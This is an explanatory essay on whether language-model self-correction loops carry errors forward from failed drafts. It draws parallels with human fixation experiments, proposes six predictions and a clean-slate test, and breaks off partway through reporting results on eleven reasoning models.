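# Error propagation in self-correction loops, and what research on human fixation predicts

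## Self-correction loops and the idea of fixation

A self-correction loop is a procedure in which a language model produces an answer, receives or writes a criticism of it, and then produces another. Programmers build such loops into coding assistants and research agents, hoping that the model will do better on a second try when it can see its first. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who have seen or just produced a flawed solution often come back with a variation on it, a tendency they call fixation. If language models do something similar, a loop meant to remove errors may also preserve them.

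### How a model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, each typically a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. The context is the model's entire input at that step, including the instructions, the task, any test results that somebody has pasted in, and everything the model has written so far. The probabilities it computes depend only on this context and the parameters fixed by training.

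Sampling is how a model picks the next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose that at some point in writing a program, the model gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of the right continuation over a wrong one. At temperature 1 it samples in those proportions, so three runs in ten go wrong. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared, to 49 to 9, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the likelier token. Above temperature 0, two attempts at the same task can therefore differ by chance alone, so retrying can help even without any criticism of the first attempt.

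A self-correction loop changes the distribution the model samples from. A clean-slate attempt, made with only the task in the context, comes from P(answer | task), while an attempt made after a failure comes from P(answer | task, failed draft, criticism). The model conditions on the failed draft just as it does on the task, so the draft can shift every later token, for better or worse. The harness, the program that runs the model's actions and controls what goes into its context, determines whether the draft stays there.

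### One loop, step by step

Take a task small enough to follow by eye: write a Python function that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and that stays fast when n is a billion. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the field, divide a typical loop into an initial response, feedback and refinement. For its initial response, let the model write this:

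```python
def total(n):
    result = 0
    for i in range(n):
        result += i
    return result
```

In Python, `range(n)` runs from 0 to n − 1, so the function leaves out the last number. The harness runs a test, in which `total(4)` returns 6 instead of 10. It adds this failure to the context and prompts the model to explain it. The model writes a criticism, for example that the loop stops one number short. The harness then prompts the model for a second attempt, with the task, the faulty code, the failed test and the criticism all in its context. The model changes `range(n)` to `range(n + 1)`, the test passes, and the procedure ends.

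The bug is gone, but the function still adds a billion numbers one at a time, when the formula n(n + 1)/2 would give the answer at once.

An error can pass from one attempt to the next in three ways, all of which the small function can illustrate. First, the model may reuse a wrong intermediate result. If the first attempt had included a note that the numbers from 1 to 4 add up to 6, the model might have relied on that figure in the second. Second, the model may imitate a wrong approach, as it did here when it repaired the slow method instead of replacing it. Third, a faulty attempt may be wrongly judged correct. If the only test had been `total(0)`, the faulty code would have returned the correct answer, 0, and the procedure would have stopped without fixing the bug. A better test corrects the misjudgement but helps much less with imitation, because a model told that the function is slow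 must still find another method with the old one in front of it.

The source of the feedback therefore matters a great deal. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where the model judges its answer using only its own abilities. Outside feedback includes information the model did not produce, such as the result of running the code, a page from a search engine or a remark from a person. Feedback can also combine the two. Many systems have the model write its own tests, so the computer that runs them is outside the model, but the expected values are the model's own guesses. If the model writes 6 as the expected value of `total(4)`, the faulty function passes the test.

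### The hope: Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two papers from March 2023 did much to popularize these loops. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model for every step, with no further training and no outside judge. The model writes an answer, then feedback that must point to something specific and propose an action, then a new answer. It repeats the feedback and revision for up to four rounds. One of the paper's illustrations continues the example above. The model writes code that sums with a loop, criticizes this as brute force, recommends the formula, and rewrites the function to use it. So the right kind of criticism can get a model to abandon a poor approach.

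The prompt for each new attempt contains the task and every earlier draft with its feedback, in order. Madaan and colleagues include this history on the intuition that it lets the model "learn from past mistakes and avoid repeating them". If models fixate as people do, seeing the earlier drafts should instead make them more likely to repeat those mistakes.

Refinement raised scores by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, and judges who compared GPT-4's dialogue replies preferred the refined version 74.6% of the time. In mathematics, however, GPT-4 rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 did not improve. The problem was the feedback, which in ChatGPT's case was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points. Several of the tasks with large gains were matters of taste,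 where a model can make a reply livelier without first finding a mistake.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory to the self-correction loop. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is added to the context for the next trial. In one simulated household task, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but went to the wrong desk, where there was no lamp to switch on. The reflection recorded where the agent had seen the lamp, and the next trial succeeded in a few steps. With such reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over repeated trials. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, Reflexion scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. In the coding version, the model sees its previous failed program alongside the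 reflection.

The same paper reports an experiment on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them, and the full procedure, with both tests and written reflections, solved 68%. With tests but no reflections, the figure was again 60%. With reflections but no tests, it fell to 52%, because the model could not tell when a program was already right and went on to damage it. A difference of eight points is only four programs, so the sizes of these differences mean little, but the explanation fits what others found later.

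Tests written by the model also missed errors. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, and about 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials with no sign of improvement. They concluded that the method could not handle tasks that require a lot of diversity and exploration. A psychologist might call the agent fixated, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

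The design was still in use in 2026, when *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* described an agent with a Reflexion loop whose memory held at most three reflections, the same limit as in the original household experiments.

### The first strong doubt

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer in the first place. They first reproduced earlier successes, which had relied on oracle labels. The procedure compared each answer with the known solution and stopped once the two matched, so the model revised only wrong answers. GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. But anyone will do well on a multiple-choice test if they are told each wrong answer is wrong and can keep trying, and there is little need for the model when the solutions are already known.

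Without the labels the gains vanished.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama-2, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a math problem, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. In one problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, which are sold at four for $5. The model correctly calculated that he would spend $75 over thirty days. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it wrongly reported a mistake.

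That wording makes errors more likely, and a plainer request did less harm. When asked simply to verify its answer, GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% in mathematics, a difference of one question in a sample of 200. No wording improved accuracy over the first answer, however. The safest reading is that intrinsic review did not help these models on these tests and made some of them much worse.

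Huang and colleagues also criticized the comparisons that had made loops look strong. In one of Self-Refine's tasks, ChatGPT had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words, and refinement raised its coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. But the original prompt had not clearly asked for all of them. With a prompt that did, a single attempt covered 81.8%, and refinement lowered that to 75.1%. Loops also require extra model calls, which could be used for independent attempts instead. In school mathematics, a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the model, also using nine responses, scored 83.0%.

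A year later, a survey by Kamoi and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. It found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks when the feedback came from prompting the model itself. Correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for self-correction, and on a few tasks whose answers can be split into parts that are easy to check separately.

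These earlier findings came from models that answered more or less directly. Since late 2024, developers have offered reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and can check and backtrack within it, so much of the correction now happens within a single attempt. The older weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked several models yes-or-no questions and then asked whether they were sure. The early reasoning model o1-preview overturned 13.2% of its correct answers, compared with 34.0% for GPT-3.5. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that wrong drafts in the context still pull reasoning models towards similar errors.

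### Fixation, anchoring and confirmation bias

Fixation is the tendency to stick with an idea one has already seen or tried when a better one is available. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, study the Einstellung effect, a form of fixation in which a familiar solution blocks the discovery of a better one. In design research, *The trade-off between design fixation and quality* defines fixation as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts", and adds that examples also help designers produce innovative ideas. *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* cautions that fixation is not a single phenomenon and that it varies with the timing, form and specificity of what people see.

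Anchoring and confirmation bias are better known than fixation and closely related to it. Anchoring, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), arises mostly when people estimate a number. They start from an available value, which may be irrelevant to the question, and adjust too little. People who had watched a wheel of fortune stop at 65 gave higher estimates of the share of United Nations members that are African than people who had watched it stop at 10. Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998) describes confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor what one already believes or expects.

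A programmer fixated on the faulty function above would try to repair it with another loop. A programmer with confirmation bias would try inputs for which the function happens to work and declare it sound. Anchoring would shift the programmer's estimate of the repair time toward a figure a colleague had just mentioned. In a self-correction loop, fixation therefore affects how the next attempt is written, and confirmation bias affects how the current one is criticized. Cheng and colleagues use anchoring to introduce their finding, but fixation seems the closer parallel, because a failed draft contains a whole method rather than just a starting value.

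Similar behaviour in people and models is weak evidence of a common cause. Sheridan and Reingold trace the chess effect to attention, which stays on the features of the board that belong to the familiar move. Other researchers link design fixation to blocked retrieval from memory. Language models also have a component called attention, which weights earlier tokens when the model computes the next one, but the shared name is not evidence that human and model attention fail in the same way. A model might repeat a draft's error because later passages in its training text usually resemble earlier ones, or because most drafts are mostly right and reusing them usually works.

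The difference matters in practice because a person cannot unsee a bad example, whereas a harness can delete one completely. A remedy that works poorly with people might therefore work well with a model, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues call some failures of self-correction human-like overthinking or perfectionism, which describes the output but leaves its cause open. Research on people offers hypotheses about which errors should carry over and under what conditions, but experiments on models are needed to show whether they do.

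## What experiments on people found, and what they predict for models

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a series of experiments with imaginary water jars. People had to work out how to measure an exact amount of water using three jars of known size, A, B and C. In one example, A holds 21 units, B holds 127, C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave people several problems they could solve with the same formula, B − A − 2C, and then one that also had a much easier solution.

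Cognition Today's *The Einstellung Effect* gives an example of the second kind of problem, with jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The recipe works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but so does filling the two smaller jars and adding them together (15 + 3 = 18). Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) recounts that people who had succeeded with the recipe tended to go back to it and miss the short solution.

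*Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020) used a similar test with letters, in which people looked for the shortest path of words through a grid. The first six grids each had only one solution, which was ten letters long. The seventh allowed that path and a six-letter one, and 35 of the 38 people in the control group took the longer path. In a final grid, only the short path worked, and 77 of all 109 participants failed to find it.

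Practice seems to strengthen the habit. The psychologists Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 practice problems with the jars and found that people became steadily less flexible as the number of problems increased. Luchins had reported no such effect, though only anecdotally.

The old method had worked every time in these puzzles, so relying on it was reasonable up to a point, but a draft that has just failed a test has no such record of success. A closer parallel in the human research is when people are shown a flawed design and must produce a better one.

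### Copying the faults of an example

David Jansson and Steven Smith ran the first experiments of this kind in 1991. Crilly and Cardoso (2017) describe the set-up in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*. Student designers worked alone on a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some received only the brief, while others also received a picture of an existing solution with faults that contradicted the brief. For instance, the measuring cup had to measure any amount, but the pictured one measured only in fixed steps.

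Designers who had seen a picture repeated its features, including its faults, more often than those who had not. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) report in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* that the effect appeared in four design problems and among both students and experienced designers.

The faults make the experiment much easier to interpret. A designer who copies a good feature may have recognised that it was good, which is not a problem. That cannot explain why a designer would copy a feature that the brief rules out.

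In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) used a task with no right answer. They asked students to invent creatures for an uninhabited planet much like Earth, and to make them as new and varied as possible. Fifty students first looked at three sample creatures for 90 seconds, and 44 saw none. All three samples had four legs, two antennae and a tail. Students in both groups then drew about three creatures each in 20 minutes. On average, 37% of a student's creatures had tails in the group that saw the samples, compared with 15% in the other group. The figures were 17% and 5% for antennae, and 19% and 14% for four legs. A second task, inventing toys, gave a similar result. Conforming to the samples went against the explicit request for novelty, though it was not an error in the ordinary sense.

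In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design Faculty*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010) tested whether expertise protects people from fixation. At a workshop for academics who taught or studied engineering design, they asked participants to devise a quick way to shell peanuts without electricity in places such as Haiti and West Africa. Nine people received only the brief. Twelve also saw a poor solution, a petrol-driven press that crushed the shells but was likely to damage the nuts and did not separate them from the shells. It would also have been complicated and expensive to make locally. Ten saw the same press along with material meant to reduce its influence on their designs.

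The twelve people who saw only the press produced fewer ideas than the nine who did not see it. Their designs included more of its features, and a larger share ran on a petrol engine. All of them knew enough to see what was wrong with the press.

Afterwards, Linsey and colleagues asked how the example had affected people's work. Both groups that had seen it said it had influenced them. The twelve without extra material tended to think the influence was good, while the other ten were unsure. The groups were small, and the difference between their answers was not statistically significant. Still, these experts seem to have noticed the influence but misjudged whether it helped.

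### Fixation on one's own first idea

In all these experiments, someone else supplied the example. In most self-correction loops, the model wrote the failed draft itself, so it matters whether people also fixate on their own work.

People in the control groups see no example, but their first idea gives them one. *Design fixation from initial examples* (Leahy, Daly and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of example. About 120 engineering students were asked to design the coffee cup or the bicycle rack. Half saw an example solution, and half drew a design of their own instead. Everyone then spent 30 minutes producing more ideas, and the researchers measured how closely these resembled the initial design. The students who started from their own idea stayed closer to it than the others did to the example they were shown. They also produced more designs, according to the University of Michigan's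 *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020), so producing more designs did not mean exploring more widely.

Daly suggests that an example from outside may prompt people to look for something new. A more mundane explanation is that all of a person's ideas reflect the same knowledge and taste, so they would resemble each other even if the first had no influence on the rest. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to erase the first idea from the designer's memory and see what came next, which is possible only with a model.

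### The dispute over warnings

Jansson and Smith told some of their designers to avoid particular faulty features, and the designers reproduced them anyway. This suggests that people don't copy faults only because they fail to notice them. In their third experiment, Smith and colleagues told one group of students that examples like the ones they had just seen restrict creativity, and asked for ideas that were very different. These students conformed to the examples as much as students who had received no such instruction. Another group, asked to imitate the examples, conformed more. The students could evidently follow an instruction to imitate the examples, but not one to depart from them.

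Other researchers found that instructions can reduce copying from an example. *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies* (Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, 2018) reviews the conflicting results. In a 2005 experiment, Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg found that pointing out an example's flaws was not enough, but that telling people to avoid repeating those flaws removed the fixation effect. Yilmaz and colleagues also reduced copying with an instruction in 2010, whereas Perttula and Sipilä had failed to do so in 2007.

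The wording cannot explain all of this, since Jansson and Smith had also told people what to avoid. The participants may matter more. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that Chrysikou and Weisberg tested psychology students with no design training, who copied physical details of the pictures. Trained designers in other experiments copied the underlying principle. A detail is probably easier to leave out on request than a principle, which can shape a design from the start without being a separate part of it.

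Vasconcelos and colleagues then ran their own larger experiment with 303 first-year engineering students. The students had to find a way for children to avoid needing larger and larger bicycles as they grew. In the first half of the experiment, the example was a modular bicycle with parts of various sizes, and the accompanying instructions ranged from forbidding students to use its features to requiring them to do so.

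| What students received | Ideas that were bicycles | Ideas with a structural feature of the example |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 60% | 12% |
| Example, with an order not to use its features | 85% | 8% |
| Example, with advice to avoid its features | 89% | 21% |
| Example, with no instruction | 90% | 11% |
| Example, with advice to consider its features | 95% | 44% |
| Example, with an order to use its features | 84% | 57% |

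As in 1993, encouragement worked but discouragement did not. The last column is a poor test of discouragement, because students who saw the example without any instruction used its structural features no more often than students who had never seen it. There was no increase for a ban to reduce. The bicycle column is more informative. Without an example, 40% of the ideas were something other than a bicycle, and with one the share fell to between 5% and 16%. Even the strictest ban did not bring the other ideas back. Students who avoided the example's joints and wheels still designed bicycles, much as the model in the earlier programming example repaired its loop but kept the slow method.

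Teaching people about fixation is a more general warning. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, gave twelve teams of master's students Jansson and Smith's three tasks, with the flawed examples, in three 20-minute sessions. In the first session, the teams produced 86 designs containing 76 copied faults, or 0.88 per design. In the next session, after a short lecture on fixation, they produced 89 designs containing 48 copied faults, or 0.54 per design.

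That is a large drop, but the lecture always came between the first and second sessions, so practice may account for part of it. The teams also counted their own faults, after the researchers told them what to look for.

Neroni and Crilly found that reading about fixation did not help people avoid it. One group read an explanation of fixation, with the water jars as its main example, and had to answer questions on it correctly before starting the letter grids. Of these 35 people, 33 still took the long path, about the same proportion as in the control group. A third group solved the jar problems themselves, and the researchers then showed them whether they had missed the short solution. In this group, 26 of 36 took the long path, so seeing one's own mistake helped, although most of the group still got stuck. Of the 168 people recruited, the researchers excluded 59 for not completing the activities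 properly, which is a lot for an effect of this size.

The two lectures may have differed in just this respect. Howard and colleagues ended theirs with three puzzles, which the students tried before hearing the answers. Some students presumably noticed themselves fixating, so they experienced fixation as well as hearing about it.

When Luchins simply told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short solution. But a later paper on the same effect, excerpted by the laboratory software company Psychology Software Tools, describes attempts to prevent or weaken it as "quite ineffective" on the whole. Warnings sometimes work, but nobody has convincingly shown under what conditions.

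### Breaks, new framings and tests

One theory treats fixation as interference in memory. Smith and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle in which people must find one word that goes with "apple", "house" and "family". The answer is "tree". People who had recently studied the pairs "apple pie", "house warming" and "family secret" did worse, because the wrong words came to mind and made it harder to think of the right one. If this theory is right, a break should help, since the wrong words have time to fade from memory. Howard and colleagues cite 2011 work by Smith and Linsey in which short breaks did help people overcome fixation.

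But in the second experiment with the imaginary creatures, students spent 23 minutes on another task between seeing the examples and starting to draw, and their conformity to the examples did not significantly decrease. The timing may explain the difference, because the delay came before these students had tried anything or become stuck. The result at least shows that time alone does not reliably weaken an example's influence.

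There is better evidence for giving people a new way to approach the problem. Linsey and colleagues gave ten of their academics extra material that described the functions the device had to perform, suggested analogies, listed possible energy sources and included a rough calculation. This group reused fewer features of the press than the people who saw the press alone, and drew on more energy sources. They also tended to produce more ideas, though still fewer than the people who had never seen the press. Some of these differences were only marginally significant, and the experiment could not show which part of the material was responsible.

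Leahy and colleagues had their students continue for another 30 minutes with Design Heuristics, a set of prompts that suggest ways of varying a design. Both groups moved further from their first solution. Because the prompts always came in the second half hour, the students might have done so anyway once they had used up their obvious ideas.

Not every technique helps. Howard and colleagues taught their teams to start with deliberately bad ideas and turn them into good ones, and the teams then copied 56 faults in 80 designs, which was worse than after the lecture alone. The students may have been tired by then, and the method took up time.

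The clearest improvement came from testing a design. In *Training Tomorrow's Designers*, Viswanathan, Esposito and Linsey (2012) asked teams of first-year students, 281 students in all, to build a small LEGO stunt car that could fly off a ramp and survive the landing. One class saw a good example made of light beams. A second saw a poor one made of heavy bricks. A third saw the same poor example with a note that called it poor and pointed out its bulky bricks and heavy, mismatched tyres. The researchers photographed the cars before testing and again a week later, and compared the share of bricks in them.

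Teams that had seen the poor car used more bricks at first than teams that had seen the good one. The warned teams used the most, though the difference between them and the unwarned teams was weak. Viswanathan and colleagues guess that the warning made students curious about the bricks. After a week of dropping, crashing and rebuilding, the three classes no longer differed significantly.

The first photographs showed the fixation in cars that were already finished, so building a car had not been enough to end it. The students later overcame it because their cars kept breaking in tests, even though they still had the faulty attempt in front of them. This makes the experiment the closest of all to a self-correction loop with outside feedback. However, the students had a week and unlimited attempts, and there was no comparison group without an example to show how fully they recovered.

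### When examples and errors help

Examples mostly did harm in the studies described so far, but much of that finding depends on what the researchers chose to measure. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) pooled 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to them and fewer kinds of idea, but their ideas were also more novel on average, and the quality of the ideas rose with the amount of copying. The benefits were greatest when people saw few examples and uncommon ones. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example leads people to search one remote area deeply instead of moving among several familiar ones.

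The link between copying and quality is a correlation, and people probably copy more from better examples. Even so, the finding rules out the simple view that seeing earlier work is bad for a solver. Howard and colleagues describe an experiment by Agogué and colleagues that also counts against this view. An example that added something original to the usual concept led people to more original ideas than no example, while a routine example led to fewer and less creative ideas.

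This is not very encouraging for self-correction loops. A model's first draft is usually close to its most probable answer, so a failed draft is more likely to resemble the routine example than the unusual one.

People can also learn from errors. Teachers correct pupils' wrong answers, and some hand out worked solutions with a deliberate mistake for pupils to find and explain. The fixation experiments include rough counterparts to both methods. Neroni and Crilly showed people the short solution they had just missed, and those people did better on a different puzzle a few minutes later. Viswanathan and colleagues described the faults in somebody else's car to students, who copied the faults anyway. Viswanathan and colleagues still advise teachers to show good and poor examples and explain what makes them good or poor, but the results from their own warned teams give this advice little support.

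Learning from a mistake is also a different goal from correcting it. A pupil who studies a mistake today benefits if they avoid it next week, when the faulty solution is no longer in front of them. A self-correction loop has to fix the mistake immediately, on the same problem, while the faulty solution is still in the model's context.

### Copying or running out of obvious ideas

Perttula and Liikkanen raised a more basic objection. Researchers had usually assumed that people conform to examples without knowing it, but many examples contain solutions that people would have thought of anyway. Someone who has already seen the obvious solutions has fewer left to discover, so they will score lower for new ideas even if the examples don't influence how they think. Perttula and Liikkanen call this the sampling probability effect.

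To test it, they asked sixteen mechanical engineering students to design automatic watering devices for house plants. Eight had four quite different examples in front of them throughout. The two groups produced about the same number of ideas, and these covered about the same number of categories, 12.9 on average with examples and 13.0 without. The students with examples did not use the categories in the examples more often than the others. The only significant difference was in the number of categories that the student had not already seen in an example, which was 6 with examples and 13 without.

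That gap comes almost entirely from the counting method. A student who had seen an electric pump got no credit for proposing one, while a student who had not seen it did. The experiment therefore demonstrates well how a difference can arise without any fixation, but it is much weaker evidence that fixation did not occur, because with eight people in each group only a large effect would have been visible. Four varied examples may also fixate people less than one, and the students were told not to replicate them. The examples sometimes helped, since in about a quarter of the cases where students with examples came up with a new partial solution, they had just referred to one of the examples.

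Students who saw no examples drew antennae on only 5% of their creatures, so the objection that antennae are simply an obvious idea cannot explain the result. Nor can it explain the faults that designers copied more often than a control group produced them. The objection still matters for models, which often repeat a mistake when they start afresh. If a second attempt contains the same bug as the first, the first may have caused it, or the model may just be prone to that bug. The only way to tell is to compare the second attempt with attempts the model makes without seeing the first.

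### How far to trust the findings

Many experiments have reproduced the central result that people copy features of examples they have seen. Marsh et al. (1996), in *How examples may (and may not) constrain creativity*, found conformity to examples in three further experiments. Ward, Patterson and colleagues list studies in which engineers and students copied from examples even when told not to, in tasks involving spill-proof cups, carpets and extraterrestrial animals.

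Purcell and Gero (1996), in *Design and other types of fixation*, noted that there was little systematic evidence on when design fixation occurs. According to Perttula and Liikkanen, Purcell and his colleagues found it only when the example shown to designers embodied principles from their own field.

The common finding that examples reduce the number of ideas is also open to doubt. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) re-examined the data from three studies. In two of them, people who had seen a detailed sketch drew more detailed sketches themselves, while people who had not seen one often wrote only a few words. Sketching takes longer, so the first group may have recorded fewer ideas for that reason alone.

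Exact replications are rare in design research. In *Replication studies in engineering design*, Rode, Jonuschies and colleagues (2024) repeated a published study of how engineers analyse machines and got different results, although the original researchers had supplied some of the materials. That study was not about fixation, but fixation experiments also use small samples and rely on researchers' judgement for scoring. Crilly and Cardoso add that the field has seldom been critical of its own methods, and that most experiments cover only the first few minutes of inventing a physical product. Most self-correction loops operate in software and mathematics, where the tasks differ somewhat from product design. The jar problems and letter grids are closer to those tasks because they have definite answers, and the effect is strong in those experiments.

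### Six predictions

The predictions below apply these findings to a language model that tries again after a failure.

1. The solver copies what is wrong. An error-conditioned attempt, made with one or more wrong drafts in the context, should contain the drafts' particular errors more often than a clean-slate attempt does. If the model makes more mistakes but of unrelated kinds, the draft has distracted it, and that is not fixation.

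2. Saying that the example is wrong often does not stop the copying. An error signal, meaning any statement in the context that a draft was wrong, should remove only part of the harm. It should work better on a fault that one can name and cut out than on a mistaken approach.

3. One's own attempts fixate too. A model should repeat errors from its own drafts at least as readily as errors from another source. A person remembers having had an idea, whereas a model receives both kinds of draft as text. Any difference would have to come from the wording of the draft or from a label that says whose it is.

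4. The solver does not notice, or misjudges the effect. A model's own report on whether a draft helped or misled it should be a poor guide, even when the model can list the draft's faults correctly.

5. A break or a new framing helps. Nothing fades from a context with time, so putting unrelated text between the draft and the next attempt should do little. The real counterpart of a break is a clean restart, in which the harness deletes the failed attempt before the model tries again, and this should work better than breaks do for people. Restating the problem with the draft still in place should help somewhat less.

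6. Examples can help when they are good, or when somebody explains their errors. Correct drafts should raise accuracy, and a wrong draft should do less harm with an explanation of its error than with a bare verdict. The human evidence is good for the first half of this prediction and thin for the second, since the students who read exactly what was wrong with the LEGO car went on to build it out of bricks.

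## Testing whether a failed attempt harms the next one

Most of these predictions can be tested by comparing how well a model does with and without a failed attempt in its context. This comparison is easy to run on a model, but there are several ways to get it wrong.

### The clean-slate test

The test compares the model's success rate on each task over many attempts from scratch with its success rate over many attempts that have a wrong draft in the context. The tasks should be ones that the model solves some of the time. A wrong draft can't lower the success rate on a task the model never solves, and a moderate pull towards the error may not show on a task it always solves. The wrong drafts should preferably be the model's own, since those are what a self-correction loop puts back into the context.

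Comparing first tries with second tries in the logs of a working loop, without running clean-slate attempts, exaggerates the harm, because the problems that reach a second try tend to be the harder ones. Suppose a model solves each of 100 easy problems with probability 90%, and each of 100 hard ones with probability 10%. It gets about 100 of the 200 right the first time, or 50%. The failures are about 10 easy problems and 90 hard ones. A second try with no memory of the first would solve about 9 of each, or 18%, so the success rate drops by 32 points even with no failed draft in the context.

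Giving every failure both a fresh retry and an informed one avoids this problem. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of agents that fix real Python bugs, uses this design. Each failed first attempt is followed by five separate retries from the original files. One retry uses the first prompt unchanged, another adds the transcript of the failure, and the other three add condensed accounts of it.

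A draft also makes the context longer, which can do harm by itself. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, keep a ledger for 400 steps with reasoning switched off. The model wrote a running count of the records on each line and never miscounted across 8,000 lines. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and codes before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, even though the block contained no mistake to copy.

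The test therefore needs a third set of attempts, with irrelevant text about as long as the draft. If a model scores 60% with no earlier text, 50% with irrelevant text and 35% with a wrong draft, then 10 of the 25 lost points come from the extra text and 15 from what the draft contains. A wrong draft for another problem would work well as the irrelevant text, since it has the right length and style. Comparing the results problem by problem also helps because, according to *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant context can flip individual answers without the change showing in the average.

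Accuracy doesn't distinguish fixation from distraction, so the last step is to measure how closely the new attempts resemble the draft, again using the clean-slate attempts as the baseline.

### Contextual drag in eleven models

Cheng and colleagues ran most of this test on eleven reasoning models. Three were proprietary (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro), and eight were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The test used eight tasks: the 2024 and 2025 editions of two mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT; graduate-level science questions (GPQA); general multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Redux); questions about short Python programs (CRUXEval-I); and an arithmetic puzzle, the Game of 24. The proprietary models took only the contests, because running them on all eight tasks cost too much.

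For each task, the researchers used wrong answers from the three open-weight models with the best clean-slate scores (the "anchor models") as drafts, which kept the drafts plausible. They tested only problems on which the anchor models had produced at least two right answers and two wrong ones, leaving, for example, 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 653 of the 1,362 in the Game of 24. Every model made 16 attempts at each problem in each condition. When there was a draft, the researchers prompted the model to check it step by step, give a verdict on it and then write a complete solution, reusing any sound ideas.

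The table gives success rates from a clean slate and then with one wrong draft.

| Model | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% → 98.8% | 99.4% → 99.4% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% → 95.0% | 99.4% → 100% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% → 88.1% | 91.1% → 84.8% | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% → 43.8% | 61.0% → 48.5% | 77.3% → 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% → 17.5% | 58.6% → 20.5% | 78.3% → 41.6% |
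| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% → 67.5% | 80.4% → 65.5% | 79.5% → 56.7% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5% → 53.1% | 63.1% → 54.2% | 75.4% → 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% → 41.3% | 49.7% → 36.9% | 78.5% → 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% → 30.6% | 42.3% → 34.2% | 76.3% → 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 8B | 21.3% → 8.1% | 10.4% → 7.4% | 35.3% → 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 33.1% → 11.9% | 19.6% → 10.1% | 40.7% → 15.6% |

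Every open-weight model scored lower with a wrong draft in all three columns. The only exceptions across the eight tasks were in HMMT 2024, where two of the small models scored slightly higher. Within a model family, greater size did little to reduce the drop, and Nemotron-32B lost more than Nemotron-7B in both contests shown here. A second wrong draft often lowered scores further. Qwen3-32B fell to 25.5% in the Game of 24, though GPT-OSS-20B recovered slightly in AIME 2024, to 21.3%.

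Retrying with the draft still in place did not remove the harm. On AIME 2024, the draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's chance of getting at least one of five attempts right from 83.1% to 40.0%.

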